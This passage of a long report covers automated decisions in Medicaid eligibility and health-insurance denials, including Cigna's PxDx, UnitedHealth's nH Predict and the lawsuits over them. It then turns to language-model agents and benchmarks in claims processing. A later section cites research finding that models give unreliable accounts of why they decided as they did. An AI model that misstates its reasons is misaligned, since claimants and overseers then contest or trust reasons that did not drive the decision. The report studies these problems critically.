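Liss and Pradhan (2024) reported in *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions* that fixing a known fault can take years and cost millions. In October 2025 the Democratic senators Ron Wyden, Elizabeth Warren and Raphael Warnock and the independent senator Bernie Sanders opened an inquiry into the contractors Deloitte, Gainwell Technologies, Conduent and General Dynamics Information Technology. In their letter to Deloitte (Senate Finance Committee, 2025), the senators expressed concern that errors in eligibility systems wrongly denied coverage to thousands of people a year. Wyden told Pradhan and Liss (2025), in *Senators Press Deloitte, Other Contractors on Errors in Medicaid Eligibility Systems*, that the companies "profit when Americans don't get health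 care".

The three Democrats' interim report, issued on 20 October 2026, also covered a fifth company, Maximus. According to EconoTimes' *Senate Democrats Seek Medicaid IT Penalties Ahead of 2027 Work Rule* (2026), no company had supplied its contracts or said how many people its systems had flagged as possibly ineligible. The senators also considered the companies' accounts of their accuracy checks inadequate. They did not estimate how many people had lost coverage because of the contractors' errors.

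The companies reject Wyden's description of their incentives. Deloitte said that its pay does not depend on removing people and that government officials decide who is eligible. Conduent said that it generally earns less when enrolment falls. Maximus said that it does not build or run the core systems in question. Outsiders cannot check Deloitte's and Conduent's claims about pay without the contracts. Deloitte's point about who decides is similar to the German credit bureau's argument that it only supplied a number.

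Contractors can profit from the way states buy software even if they gain nothing from removing people. If a state pays separately for each change, the contractor earns money from every new rule and possibly from fixing its own mistakes. Federal and state governments spent $9.0 billion on Medicaid systems in fiscal 2025, of which contractors received about $7.4 billion (82 per cent). The federal government can cover 90 per cent of development costs, so a $10 million upgrade may cost the state only $1 million, which gives the state less reason to bargain.

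The senators want contractors to repair faults at no extra cost and to pay penalties when faults wrongly end coverage. They also propose independent audits, regular reports on errors and public access to the contracts. None of this is required yet. According to MACPAC, which advises Congress on Medicaid, change is also hard because the systems are complicated and costly to alter, and because states that insist on earlier Medicaid experience have fewer companies to choose from.

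### Proving 80 hours of work

President Trump's tax and spending law of July 2025 will require many adults to show that they work, study or volunteer in order to keep Medicaid, starting on 1 January 2027. The same systems will have to decide whether people meet this requirement, which is much harder than deciding whether a wage is below a limit.

The rule applies mainly to adults who enrolled under the Medicaid expansion that 40 states and the District of Columbia adopted. They can earn up to 138 per cent of the poverty level, which is $22,025 for a single person in 2026, according to Families USA's *Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* (2026). An estimated 18.5 million people will have to meet the requirement or qualify for an exemption. They can meet it through 80 hours a month of work or other approved activity, half-time education or enough monthly income. People who care for a child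 under 14 or are "medically frail" are exempt.

As with ordinary renewals, the government wants states to check existing data before asking people for proof. Employees with steady pay are the easiest to check. The law sets the income test at 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage, or $580 a month. But employers usually report wages by the quarter. A quarterly record of $1,800 could mean $600 every month, which passes each month, or $1,800 in January and nothing in February or March, which passes only for January. Michigan's fraud system had gone wrong because of the same gap between quarterly records and shorter periods.

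Wage records don't cover volunteering, and they may omit self-employed people entirely. Medical frailty, which includes blindness, disability and substance use disorders, is even harder to verify. NASDDDS's *Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* explains that at a renewal, the state must first try to verify the condition from its own data and must require documents if it can't. A state may find evidence in old medical claims, but this works badly for people who are ill and have not been able to see a doctor.

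States also had little time to program the details. CMS issued its rule on 1 June 2026, seven months before the deadline, and it differed so much from what states expected that consultants and advocates said months of preparation would be wasted. Governing's *Medicaid Work Requirements Are Becoming an IT Challenge for States* (2026) reports that states had by then committed tens of millions of dollars to contractors. In the autumn a federal court in Boston ruled on how the requirement applies to medically frail people. Two Democrats in Congress, Wyden and Frank Pallone, welcomed the decision but warned that states might not know the final rule for months.

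The federal government pays for most of the new software. *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law* (Liss and Pradhan, 2026) cites state documents showing that agencies expect to spend millions and save considerably more by removing people from benefits. CMS told states in February 2026 that technology companies had pledged more than $600 million in free or discounted products and services. That is about 8 per cent of what contractors earned from Medicaid systems in fiscal 2025, though the value of a discount depends on what the company would otherwise have charged.

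People subject to the requirement will also go through renewal twice a year instead of once. If an eligible person has a 5 per cent chance of losing coverage over paperwork at each renewal, the chance over a year rises from 5 per cent to almost 10.

### The argument over the requirement

Supporters say the work requirement keeps people from getting benefits they do not deserve and cuts Medicaid spending by $300 billion over a decade. CMS's *Community Engagement* also argues that work, education and volunteering can help people "escape isolation and dependency" and become self-sufficient. Critics reply that most of the people affected already work, and that they are more likely to lose coverage because they fail to prove they meet the requirement than because they fail to meet it.

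The savings figure cannot settle this dispute, because Medicaid saves the same amount whether it drops someone who refuses to work or a worker whose payslip went missing.

Nebraska started early, in May 2026, and provides the first evidence. More than nine in ten people who were subject to the work requirement and due for renewal in July and August qualified. The state denied 533 people, of whom 43, or 8 per cent, lost coverage because they did not meet the requirement, according to MPR News' *U.S. gives states 6 more months to remove people from Medicaid* (2026). Most of the others had not shown that they were working or exempt. Some may have been neither, but Nebraska had not established that.

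These early results fit the critics' prediction about paperwork better than the supporters' picture of people who choose not to work. They also suggest that a state with good data can get most people through the process. But they cover only two months in one small state, so they are weak evidence of what will happen in the rest of the country.

The official national forecasts are much larger. CMS projected that the work requirement would reduce enrolment by about 2.3 million in fiscal 2027, according to Mondaq's *CMS Issues Interim Final Rule Imposing Medicaid Work Requirements for Expansion Populations*. The Congressional Budget Office expects it to leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034. Neither figure separates people who do not meet the requirement from those who meet it but fail to document it.

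The experience of SNAP suggests how quickly such changes can reduce enrolment. The 2025 law extended that programme's existing work requirement to more people, including those aged 55 to 64. Participation fell from 41.7 million in June 2025 to 35.9 million in August 2026, a 14 per cent drop that was faster than forecasters had expected. In Arizona it fell by about half, which state officials blamed on their own difficulty putting the new rules in place. Joan Alker, who directs the Georgetown centre, told the Associated Press that there was "simply no way for states to do this right", in a story republished by ABC News as *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026). She thought better technology would probably help, but at great expense.

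### Six months to test the systems

On 13 November 2026, after several states had warned that they would not be ready, CMS offered them an optional grace period until 30 June 2027. A state that takes it must still ask people about work and send them notices, but it does not have to deny or end anyone's coverage for failing the work requirement, and it will not face penalties for errors in applying it during those months.

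A careful state could use the time to run the new rules on real cases and investigate everyone the system would have dropped. It might then discover a fault, such as a large employer missing from a wage database, before anyone lost coverage because of it. Kentucky and the Wall Street brokerages of the 1960s found such faults only after they were relying on their new systems.

The trial will be less useful for predicting how many people return their forms. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *State Can Use Temporary Reprieve to Reduce Harm From Medicaid Work Requirement* urges states to tell people plainly that they can stay covered even if they do not meet the requirement, because some may otherwise read the notices and give up on Medicaid without applying. But people who know that nothing will happen to them may not bother to reply, and a state could then wrongly conclude that they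 are not working.

The centre wants Congress to repeal the requirement and would have preferred a full delay with no notices. Congress may change the law, since the Democrats who take control in January want to roll it back. Either way, the grace period should make CMS's projection for fiscal 2027 too high, because a state that uses the whole period will have only three months to drop people before the fiscal year ends on 30 September.

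States have until 11 December to tell CMS whether they will use the grace period. Casolo (2026), in *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement*, named Connecticut and California among the early states planning to use it. By 24 November, about a dozen states had said they would. Iowa, where the work requirement was due to start on 1 December, said it would not.

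## 2022 to 2026: the dispute over doctors' review of automated denials

Eligibility for Medicaid depends mostly on income and household, and the law lets a computer determine much of that. Whether a patient needs a blood test or another week in a nursing home is a medical question, and state law or the insurance contract often requires a clinician to answer it. Software can reject a duplicate bill by itself, but a doctor usually has to sign a denial that says a treatment was not medically necessary. Insurers, patients and regulators disagree about what the doctor has to do before signing.

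### A list, a mismatch and a signature

In 2010 Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, brought in Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, to find savings. Refusing a claim on medical grounds could cost a few hundred dollars, because a nurse screened it and a doctor then reviewed it. Many tests cost no more than that, so Cigna paid for them instead. Muney's team built a cheaper way to refuse claims, described in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an article for the news organisation ProPublica.

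The system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), uses a list of procedures and the diagnoses that Cigna accepts as a reason for each. If the codes on a claim match the list, the software pays. Otherwise, it marks the claim for denial, and a Cigna doctor signs these denials in batches. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors did not see patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took about ten seconds. Nobody had considered the individual cases, so these were fully delegated decisions despite the signatures.

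Cigna's calculations for one nerve test show why it wanted the system. In 2014 it was paying every claim for the test without review. It estimated that adding the test to the list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Reviewing those claims before denying them, even at $150 each, would have cost more than the denials saved. Cigna acknowledged in its presentation that patients might have to pay more themselves, and it added the test.

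### Where the 1.2 seconds came from

According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The counts came from an internal spreadsheet that listed how many PxDx cases each doctor had handled. One doctor handled 121,000 in January and February, and two others handled more than 80,000 and 63,000. Former Cigna doctors said all of these cases were denials. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about them.

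Rucker and colleagues do not show in their article how they calculated the time. An average of 1.2 seconds implies about 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours, for 300,000 claims. At that rate, the doctor with 121,000 denials would have spent about 40 hours on them, one working week out of nearly nine. A counter on the article's web page used a slightly different rate. In a reader's saved copy of the page, it showed 6,618 possible denials in 5,515 seconds, which is 1.2 claims a second, or 0.83 seconds each.

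The exact figure matters little, since nobody can read a medical record in either time. The doctors signed whole batches at once, so the figure does not measure how long a doctor looked at any one claim.

### The case for reviewing in bulk

Cigna (2023) said the coverage had misrepresented a process for paying doctors faster. PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests, and Cigna says it automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims that PxDx checks. If that rate held in early 2022, the 300,000 denials came out of about 5 million claims. The check happens after treatment, so it does not stop anyone getting care. A doctor whose claim fails can appeal or resubmit it with an updated diagnosis code, and a doctor in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for the refused amount.

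Cigna also says that it does not profit from denials, because the savings go to its clients, mainly employers and other organisations that pay for their members' care. Such clients do object when an administrator pays too much. Emerson (2026) reported in *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth* that six employers sued UnitedHealth, the country's largest health insurer, in October 2026. They allege that it improperly approved claims and charged undisclosed fees.

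Whether PxDx saves time depends on what it is compared with. It is much faster than having a nurse and a doctor read every claim, but for the nerve test it replaced automatic payment, which was at least as fast. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who now helps doctors in disputes with insurers, made the same objection about the system as a whole.

Cigna's defence that this is standard practice is stronger. Muney said he had built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, and Medicare's contractors also apply coverage rules that depend on the diagnosis code. ProPublica replies that Medicare's automatic system rejects wrongly coded claims but does not refuse payment on medical grounds. The two are hard to distinguish when an insurer treats a missing diagnosis code as evidence that a test was unnecessary. A clearer difference is that Cigna promised in its plans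 that a medical director would make the decision.

Cigna also says PxDx uses no artificial intelligence or algorithms. It is probably right about artificial intelligence, but matching codes against a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word. Even a simple list can lead to wrong decisions, such as denying a claim for a necessary test because the doctor entered the wrong code, or paying for an unnecessary test because its code was accepted.

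### Predicting the end of a nursing-home stay

UnitedHealth's nH Predict is used in decisions about more expensive care, which the insurer often makes while the patient is still receiving it. After a hospital stay, an older person may need rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility. In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, the insurer decides how long to keep paying for that care. UnitedHealth uses its subsidiary naviHealth to manage these stays.

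nH Predict compares a new patient with similar past patients. It estimates how long she will stay, how much function she will regain and what help she will need at home. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) explains what happens next. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses the estimate to plan the discharge and to help set the dates for reviewing whether she still needs the facility. At a review, the coordinator can extend coverage but cannot end it. Doubtful cases go to a medical director, who is a physician. About 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors work this way. The company says the medical directors alone issue denials, using Medicare's criteria and without relying on nH Predict.

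The families who sued in November 2023 allege that the software took the physicians' place. The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter, a prominent critic of insurers, also repeats the complaint's best-known figure, that patients won about 90 per cent of appeals. Only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed, so this is not the error rate for all denials.

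Potter also cites internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that margin is less than five hours. If naviHealth enforced such a target, staff had a strong reason to follow the prediction, even if a physician signed every denial.

The timing of reviews can also affect the result. If each review had a 15 per cent chance of ending in a denial, a patient who had four reviews would have a 48 per cent chance of losing coverage. A tool that prompts earlier or more frequent reviews could therefore increase denials without deciding any of them. UnitedHealth says that coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgement.

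The company defends the reviews themselves as serving Medicare Advantage's purpose. Congress wanted private plans to control costs, and a patient who could recover just as well at home does not qualify for a skilled nursing facility.

### What the judges have decided so far

Both lawsuits now depend heavily on what the insurers promised in writing. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because the Medicare Act overrides state law on those points. He let the contract claims proceed because UnitedHealth's coverage documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

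In March 2025 a federal judge in California considered Cigna's argument that its doctors made the decisions because they operated PxDx. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), he rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He was interpreting the plan's wording and testing whether the plaintiffs had a plausible case, not deciding whether their allegations about the doctors were true.

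The same ruling removed three of the six plaintiffs because Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had not handled their claims. A patient can hardly know which software was used to deny her claim. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* (2025) reports that Cigna says it tells the patient and the doctor whenever it uses PxDx. That practice helped Cigna against these three plaintiffs, but it would also give other patients proof that PxDx handled their claims.

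In the UnitedHealth case, a magistrate judge ordered the company in March 2026 to hand over documents going back to January 2017. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) covers how nH Predict works, whether its developers meant it to replace physicians, what savings the company expected from buying naviHealth, and how it evaluated and paid the staff involved. The company must also identify its internal AI review board, but it can withhold the source code, data, rules and medical guidelines behind the tool. The plaintiffs may therefore learn more about what managers told staff to do with a prediction, which bears on who made the decisions, than about how the software calculated it.

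The order cites a Senate report's finding that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The company began using both at the same time, so the increase alone cannot show which caused it. The magistrate judge did not decide whether the company uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

| | Cigna and PxDx | UnitedHealth and nH Predict |
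|---|---|---|
| Main allegation | Doctors signed denials without reviewing claims | Software replaced physicians in coverage decisions |
| Company's answer | Medical directors review the mismatches | Only physicians deny, and they do not rely on the tool |
| Procedural rulings | Some claims proceed, others dismissed | Contract claims proceed, and the company must produce documents |
| Request to sue as a class | Due 29 October 2026 under a timetable both sides proposed | Due 31 December 2026 under the May timetable |
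| Trial | Set for 30 November 2027 before that proposal | Case to be ready about 6 December 2027 |
| Finding that the company broke a law or contract | None | None |

The Cigna dates come from the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which the parties filed in August. By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, and a parallel case over PxDx was under way in Connecticut. The UnitedHealth dates come from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). They may be postponed, because on 1 September the magistrate judge gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and asked both sides to propose new dates for the remaining steps.

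She also let UnitedHealth add the defence that courts may not award damages if doing so would mean second-guessing insurance rates filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs claim that members overpaid for their insurance, as the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) explains. The defence could let UnitedHealth avoid paying damages for those alleged overpayments without a court ever settling how its staff used nH Predict.

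### Maryland stops automatic downcoding

A regulator reached a conclusion much sooner in a dispute over Cigna paying less for some office visits. Doctors bill these visits at several levels, with higher codes for more complex visits. Under a new policy that took effect in October 2025, Cigna could lower certain visit codes by one level and pay the smaller amount, a practice called downcoding. A doctor who disagreed had to appeal and send more documents.

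The policy targeted doctors who billed high-level codes more often than their peers. That might catch a doctor who exaggerates, but it would also catch one who treats sicker patients. Cigna may not be able to tell them apart from its claim data alone.

Maryland's insurance regulator opened an investigation in November 2025 and settled it four months later. In *MIA v. Cigna Health and Life Insurance Company* (2026), it found that Cigna had changed codes on its own assessment and delayed money owed to doctors. Cigna consented to the order, paid an $80,000 penalty and had to stop the automatic reductions within 30 days. The order is based on Maryland's prompt-payment law, so the regulator did not have to decide whether the software was AI or whether a clinician had reviewed anything.

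The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Bulletin 26-9* (2026) then reminded all insurers of the rule. An insurer cannot change a code and then leave the doctor to prove the original was right. If it doubts a code, it can ask for specific information before deciding, or refuse part of the claim and give its reasons. If an audit shows a pattern of wrong coding, the insurer can require records with each future claim.

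Cigna told The Baltimore Sun that its policy followed American Medical Association guidelines and affected about 1 per cent of doctors in its network (*Maryland orders Cigna to halt underpaying doctors or give cause*). The association had asked Cigna in August 2025 to withdraw the policy, saying it conflicted with those guidelines (*AMA Letter to Cigna on Evaluation and Management Claim Review program*, 2025). Maryland's regulator looked at the state's five largest health insurers and did not find the other four downcoding, though it had taken similar action against Aetna in 2021.

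### Laws that require a clinician

Bloomberg Government counted California, Colorado and Utah among the states that had passed laws on automated systems by April 2025. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is aimed directly at health insurers. Other states followed with different wording:

| State law | In force | Main rule on medical necessity |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | January 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or change care; a qualified clinician must decide |
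| Texas, SB 815 | September 2025 | An automated system may not make a denial, wholly or partly |
| Nebraska, LB 77 | January 2026 | An AI-based algorithm may not be the sole basis for a denial |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must review each denial individually and use independent judgement |

Nebraska's wording is the easiest to satisfy, since an insurer could argue that a doctor's quick approval gives the denial a second basis. It also applies only to AI, and Cigna says PxDx is not AI. California's law avoids that argument by covering any "algorithm, or other software tool". It also requires the clinician to consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, which a doctor signing denials in batches could not do.

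All four laws restrict denials but let insurers approve claims automatically. A mistaken approval costs the plan money, but the patient does not have to fight for treatment.

These laws do not cover everyone, because federal law generally keeps states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves and largely overrides state rules for Medicare Advantage. The use of nH Predict in Medicare Advantage therefore falls mainly under federal rules. Since 2024, those rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions on each patient's circumstances, and CMS has told insurers that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending coverage.

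### How anyone could check

A rule requiring a person to make the decision is hard to enforce if the only record of their review is a signature. California's law lets regulators inspect the software, but it sets no minimum time for the clinician's review. ProPublica could challenge Cigna's reviews because Cigna happened to keep monthly counts and someone disclosed them.

A minimum review time would stop the most extreme cases. If doctors had spent five minutes on each of the 300,000 denials, they would have needed 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for the two months. Muney objected that manual review would require many more doctors and add to the cost of medicine. But at, say, $150 an hour, a five-minute review costs $12.50, far less than the $135 Cigna expected to save on each nerve test. Obtaining the medical record would add costs for both the insurer and the doctor's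 office. A minimum time is also easy to evade, because a doctor can leave a claim open on the screen without reading it.

A log of which files the doctor opened is better evidence. It can show that she never opened a file, though not whether she read the ones she did open. If she has no access to the patient's record, she can only check the software's matching, however long she takes.

One way to test whether the review changes anything is to record how often doctors disagree with the software. Suppose 2 per cent of the claims that the software marks for denial should be paid. A doctor who reviews 1,000 of them properly should disagree about 20 times, and one who never disagrees is almost certainly not reviewing them. However, a low rate of disagreement may only mean that the software is good, and a quota for disagreements would encourage doctors to overturn denials at random. A regulator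 could instead have insurers add some claims that independent doctors have already judged payable to those marked for denial, and count how many the reviewers approve.

None of these checks would catch a doctor who reads the file and applies the same faulty rule as the software. Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with bone pain, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna denied the claim through PxDx. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. Cigna paid only after an outside doctor read his record and found the test necessary, seven months after he had taken it.

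## 2023 to 2026: language models take on the cases rules could not settle

Cigna's PxDx only compares codes, so it could not have read Nick van Terheyden's medical record. Most automatic adjudication has the same limit, because its rules need facts in fixed fields. Letters, doctors' notes and disputes about what happened therefore went to the exception queue for staff to read.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read this material too. Suppose a customer emails her insurer that the power went off at ten on Tuesday night and came back at six the next evening. The insurer pays for spoiled food after 12 hours without power, but its rule-based software cannot work out the length of the outage from her sentence. A language model can turn the sentence into a figure of 20 hours, and the software can then apply the rule. The insurer can also leave judgements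 to the model, such as whether her account is believable.

Organisations increasingly use these models as "agents", which carry out several steps in a row, such as looking up a policy and then asking for a missing document. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Now Running the Back Office at Insurance Giants*, insurers' AI agents read emails and scanned forms, apply the policy rules and can often trigger a payment.

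Marco Argenti, the chief information officer of Goldman Sachs, explains the appeal of AI agents in American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*. Good rules already handle most of a bank's transactions, but a bank may process hundreds of millions a day, and staff have to deal with whatever does not fit. He spoke of thousands of exceptions if even 1 per cent fall outside the rules, though 1 per cent of 100 million is a million.

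### What the agents decide and what staff approve

Allianz has used AI agents in Australia since July 2025 to process claims under A$500 for food spoiled in a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven agents, each with its own task: planning the work, monitoring data security, checking the policy, comparing the claim with weather records, looking for fraud, calculating the payment and writing a summary. A member of staff then decides whether to pay. All this takes less than five minutes, and Allianz reports an 80 per cent cut in processing and settlement time.

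Such claims used to take four days or more because staff dealt with serious storm damage first. Most of the time saved was therefore probably waiting time, which any method of getting small claims out of the queue would have reduced.

According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, possible rejections go to experienced claims handlers, and managers compare the AI agents' recommendations with the final outcomes. But a handler who accepted them all would produce a perfect match, even if some recommendations were wrong. Allianz's German pet insurance business also handled 49.7 per cent of claims fully automatically in 2025.

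Aetna uses AI agents on complex medical claims that need manual review. The agents "automate resolutions and recommend next-best actions", according to CVS Health's May 2026 announcement, *Aetna reduces claims processing time by more than 20 percent with AI*. The announcement gives no error rate and does not specify which resolutions a person has to approve.

Goldman's agents, built on Anthropic's model Claude, are for trade accounting and vetting new clients. They decide small questions, such as whether to ask for another document, or whether a client's spouse who part-owns the same company needs a separate check. People stay involved. In early 2026 the project was still "in the early stages", according to OODA Loop's *Goldman Sachs is tapping Anthropic's AI model to automate accounting, compliance roles*, and the bank has published no measured results. Trade accounting is a relatively safe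 place to start. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told American Banker that a program can check an amount the model extracts against the bank's ledger. There is often no similar record for checking a judgement about a client's documents.

Benefits agencies are moving in the same direction. Michigan's health department has an AI tool that reads food-aid cases line by line before benefits are paid, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Staff could review only a small number of cases by hand, whereas the tool is meant to scan all of them and flag discrepancies. Eligibility staff still make every decision. The tool runs on Google's Vertex AI, which supports both language models and older kinds of machine learning, and the department has not made clear which kind it uses.

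Michigan has a financial reason to use the tool to find mistakes in what it pays, but not to find applicants it wrongly rejected. Under the 2025 tax and spending law, a state's share of food-aid costs depends on its payment error rate, which does not include wrongful rejections.

AP (2026) reported that Nevada's employment agency was about to use a Google AI tool on unemployment appeals. Officials said it could produce a ruling in five minutes, while the work takes between ten minutes and several hours without it. Two employees will be involved in the process, and a person must verify the result. The agency had been considering the launch since summer 2024 but delayed it because the tool's accuracy was disappointing. An appeal is often the first time a person looks at an automated decision, so a careless check at this stage would do more harm than one at the start.

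### Testing models on benefits and claims

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, with Colorado's unemployment agency, of a tool that helps adjudicators write follow-up questions. One language model reads the worker's and employer's accounts and suggests topics to follow up, such as an accusation of sleeping on a night shift. The adjudicator picks the topics, another model drafts questions, and the adjudicator edits them. The researchers used real past cases to compare adjudicators with and without the tool, and the agency's quality reviewers graded the questions.

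Questions written with the tool were much better than those in the old files, and staff rated the tool highly. But the questions were no better than the unaided group's, and the tool saved no time. Taking part in the trial seems to have improved everyone's work, perhaps because people knew reviewers would grade it. The tool may still have made different adjudicators' work more alike. Without the unaided group, the agency would have credited the software with the whole improvement. The published figures from Aetna and Allianz don't include a control group like this.

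*InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six language models on 3,780 invented car, property and health claims. The researchers broke each claim into true-or-false rules, such as whether an exclusion applied, and also asked the models whether to pay and how much. Four human experts judged a sample of about a tenth of the claims.

| Share correct | Six models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Individual rules | 87.1–95.5% | 94.0% |
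| Every rule in a claim | 14.7–36.9% | 92.5% |
| Whether to pay | 74.2–80.2% | 96.8% |
| Whether to pay and how much | 47.5–73.2% | 96.3% (amount only) |

The best model did slightly better than the experts on individual rules and far worse on whole claims. An average claim involved about 23 rules. If a model has an independent 95.5 per cent chance of getting each rule right, it gets all 23 right only about 35 per cent of the time, which is close to the best model's actual result. The experts' mistakes were concentrated in a few claims.

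The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because, unlike the experts, they did not see the text of the rules when deciding whether to pay. An insurer would normally supply the rules, so the gap in practice is probably smaller. The models' other weakness is harder to explain away. It appeared when facts in a claim were changed so that an intermediate conclusion, such as whether the policy covered the loss, should reverse. When a model had reached the right conclusion on the original claim, it got the changed version wrong 29 to 40 per cent of the time.

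Checking only the payouts would miss many of these faults. In 48 per cent of all claims, the model that was most accurate on individual rules made the right payment decision but got at least one rule wrong.

### How a model's errors differ from a rule's

A language model's mistakes are less regular than those of Wells Fargo's mortgage tool, which would have refused the same borrower every time for a reason anyone could have found by reading the code. *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from 2025 on 300 underwriting tasks at a fictional insurer. The models got between 30 and 90 per cent right. For two of the strongest, the score dropped by roughly 20 per cent when a task counted only if the model got it right in every one of up to four separate runs.

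If a model that gets 90 per cent of tasks right failed the same tasks every time, it would still get 90 per cent right in all four runs. If its failures were independent, that figure would be 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent. A drop of about 20 per cent, to roughly 72 per cent, is closer to the second figure, so many of the failures probably did not recur in every run. However, another language model played the underwriter asking for help, and its answers may have varied too.

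This variation tends to affect borderline cases. In a grading experiment, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a model called Jev judged the same items five times and changed its verdict at least once on about 3 per cent of them. Its probability estimate for each of those items was close to 50 per cent. An applicant whom a model narrowly refuses might therefore succeed by reapplying with the same facts.

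A model that gives the same answer every time a test is repeated may still change its answer when the instructions are reworded. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked three models to select genes from scientific data, and each gave the same selection on every repeat. When the researchers slightly reworded the instructions, the overlap score between the original and new selections was 0.15 for Gemini, 0.85 for ChatGPT and 1, the maximum, for Claude. If a claimant's wording can have a similar effect, two people with the same facts could get different results because one writes more fluently.

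Language models' explanations are also less reliable than those of rule systems. A rule system can record which test an applicant failed, but a language model generates its explanation as more text, which may not describe what produced the decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models give unreliable accounts of what change in the facts would have altered their answer, which is the kind of explanation the EU's Court of Justice suggested for the Austrian phone customer. A company could produce a more reliable explanation by running the model again several times with different facts.

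A false reason is particularly damaging in benefits decisions. In California, the notice of a food-aid decision is often the only visible justification for it, according to *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025). If the stated reason is false, a claimant who appeals against it may be contesting something that did not affect the decision.

Reconstructing an old decision can also be difficult. The researchers who tested Jev requested the latest version of the model and, in their main runs, did not record which version they were using. An insurer that did the same could not be sure of rerunning last year's claims on the version used to decide them.

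Many organisations may also depend on the same few models. The Forrester analyst warned that an outage, a price rise or an update at one supplier could disrupt a bank's critical work. An update could change decisions at every customer of that supplier at once, much as Equifax's coding fault reached many lenders. Using different suppliers helps only if their models make different mistakes. In *InsClaimBench*, models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba all failed most often on the rule about whether the policy excluded an expense. The rule may have been hard or ambiguous, but an applicant who goes from one insurer to another would run into the same problem.

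### What an institution loses when it no longer needs clerks

The exception queue was one of the last places in an automated office where staff still used their own judgement. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that replacing these staff removes a little-noticed check on institutions. Voters and customers influence governments and companies openly, but institutions also serve people because they depend on them as taxpayers, workers and officials. An official can interpret a harsh law leniently or refuse an order, and even a dictatorship needs enough police willing to obey.

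An institution that needs no officials loses that restraint. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this is part of AI's appeal, because AI systems that stay under control do not take bribes, build up rival power or object on principle. Competition also pushes organisations to automate, since one that keeps its staff may fall behind.

Colorado's eligibility workers provided a modest example of this check when they entered fictitious data to get round a system they knew was wrong. An agent instructed to follow the rules might not do that. In Michigan, MiDAS issued fraud accusations at night, when nobody was there to object.

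Staff have often been a poor check. Magesh and colleagues cite estimates that 44 per cent of food-stamp denials are incorrect, and describe a "benefits roulette" in which the result may depend more on the adjudicator than on the facts. People ran the old Dutch grants office, signed Cigna's batches of denials and worked on Robodebt, so an applicant might reasonably prefer a consistent machine.

This reply is convincing about everyday accuracy, but Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with extreme cases. They accept that institutions run by people have seized property and committed genocide, though they claim that needing people's cooperation limited how far such institutions could go and how long they could last, a limit that an error rate cannot measure.

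Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that their scenario leaves out conflict and organised resistance, and includes only feedback that makes matters worse. The lawsuits over MiDAS and Robodebt, and the new state laws on medical denials, support him. However, resistance like this often depends on information from inside the organisation, such as the Cigna spreadsheet that reached ProPublica.

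If each employee who knows that a policy is unlawful has an independent 1 per cent chance of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one does so is over 99 per cent with 500 such employees but less than 10 per cent with ten. Real employees' decisions are not independent, because they share managers and fear the same punishments, and Robodebt ran for about four years despite all the officials who worked on it. Keeping staff also achieves little if they see only a summary and a button to click.

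## What a touchless rate counts and leaves out

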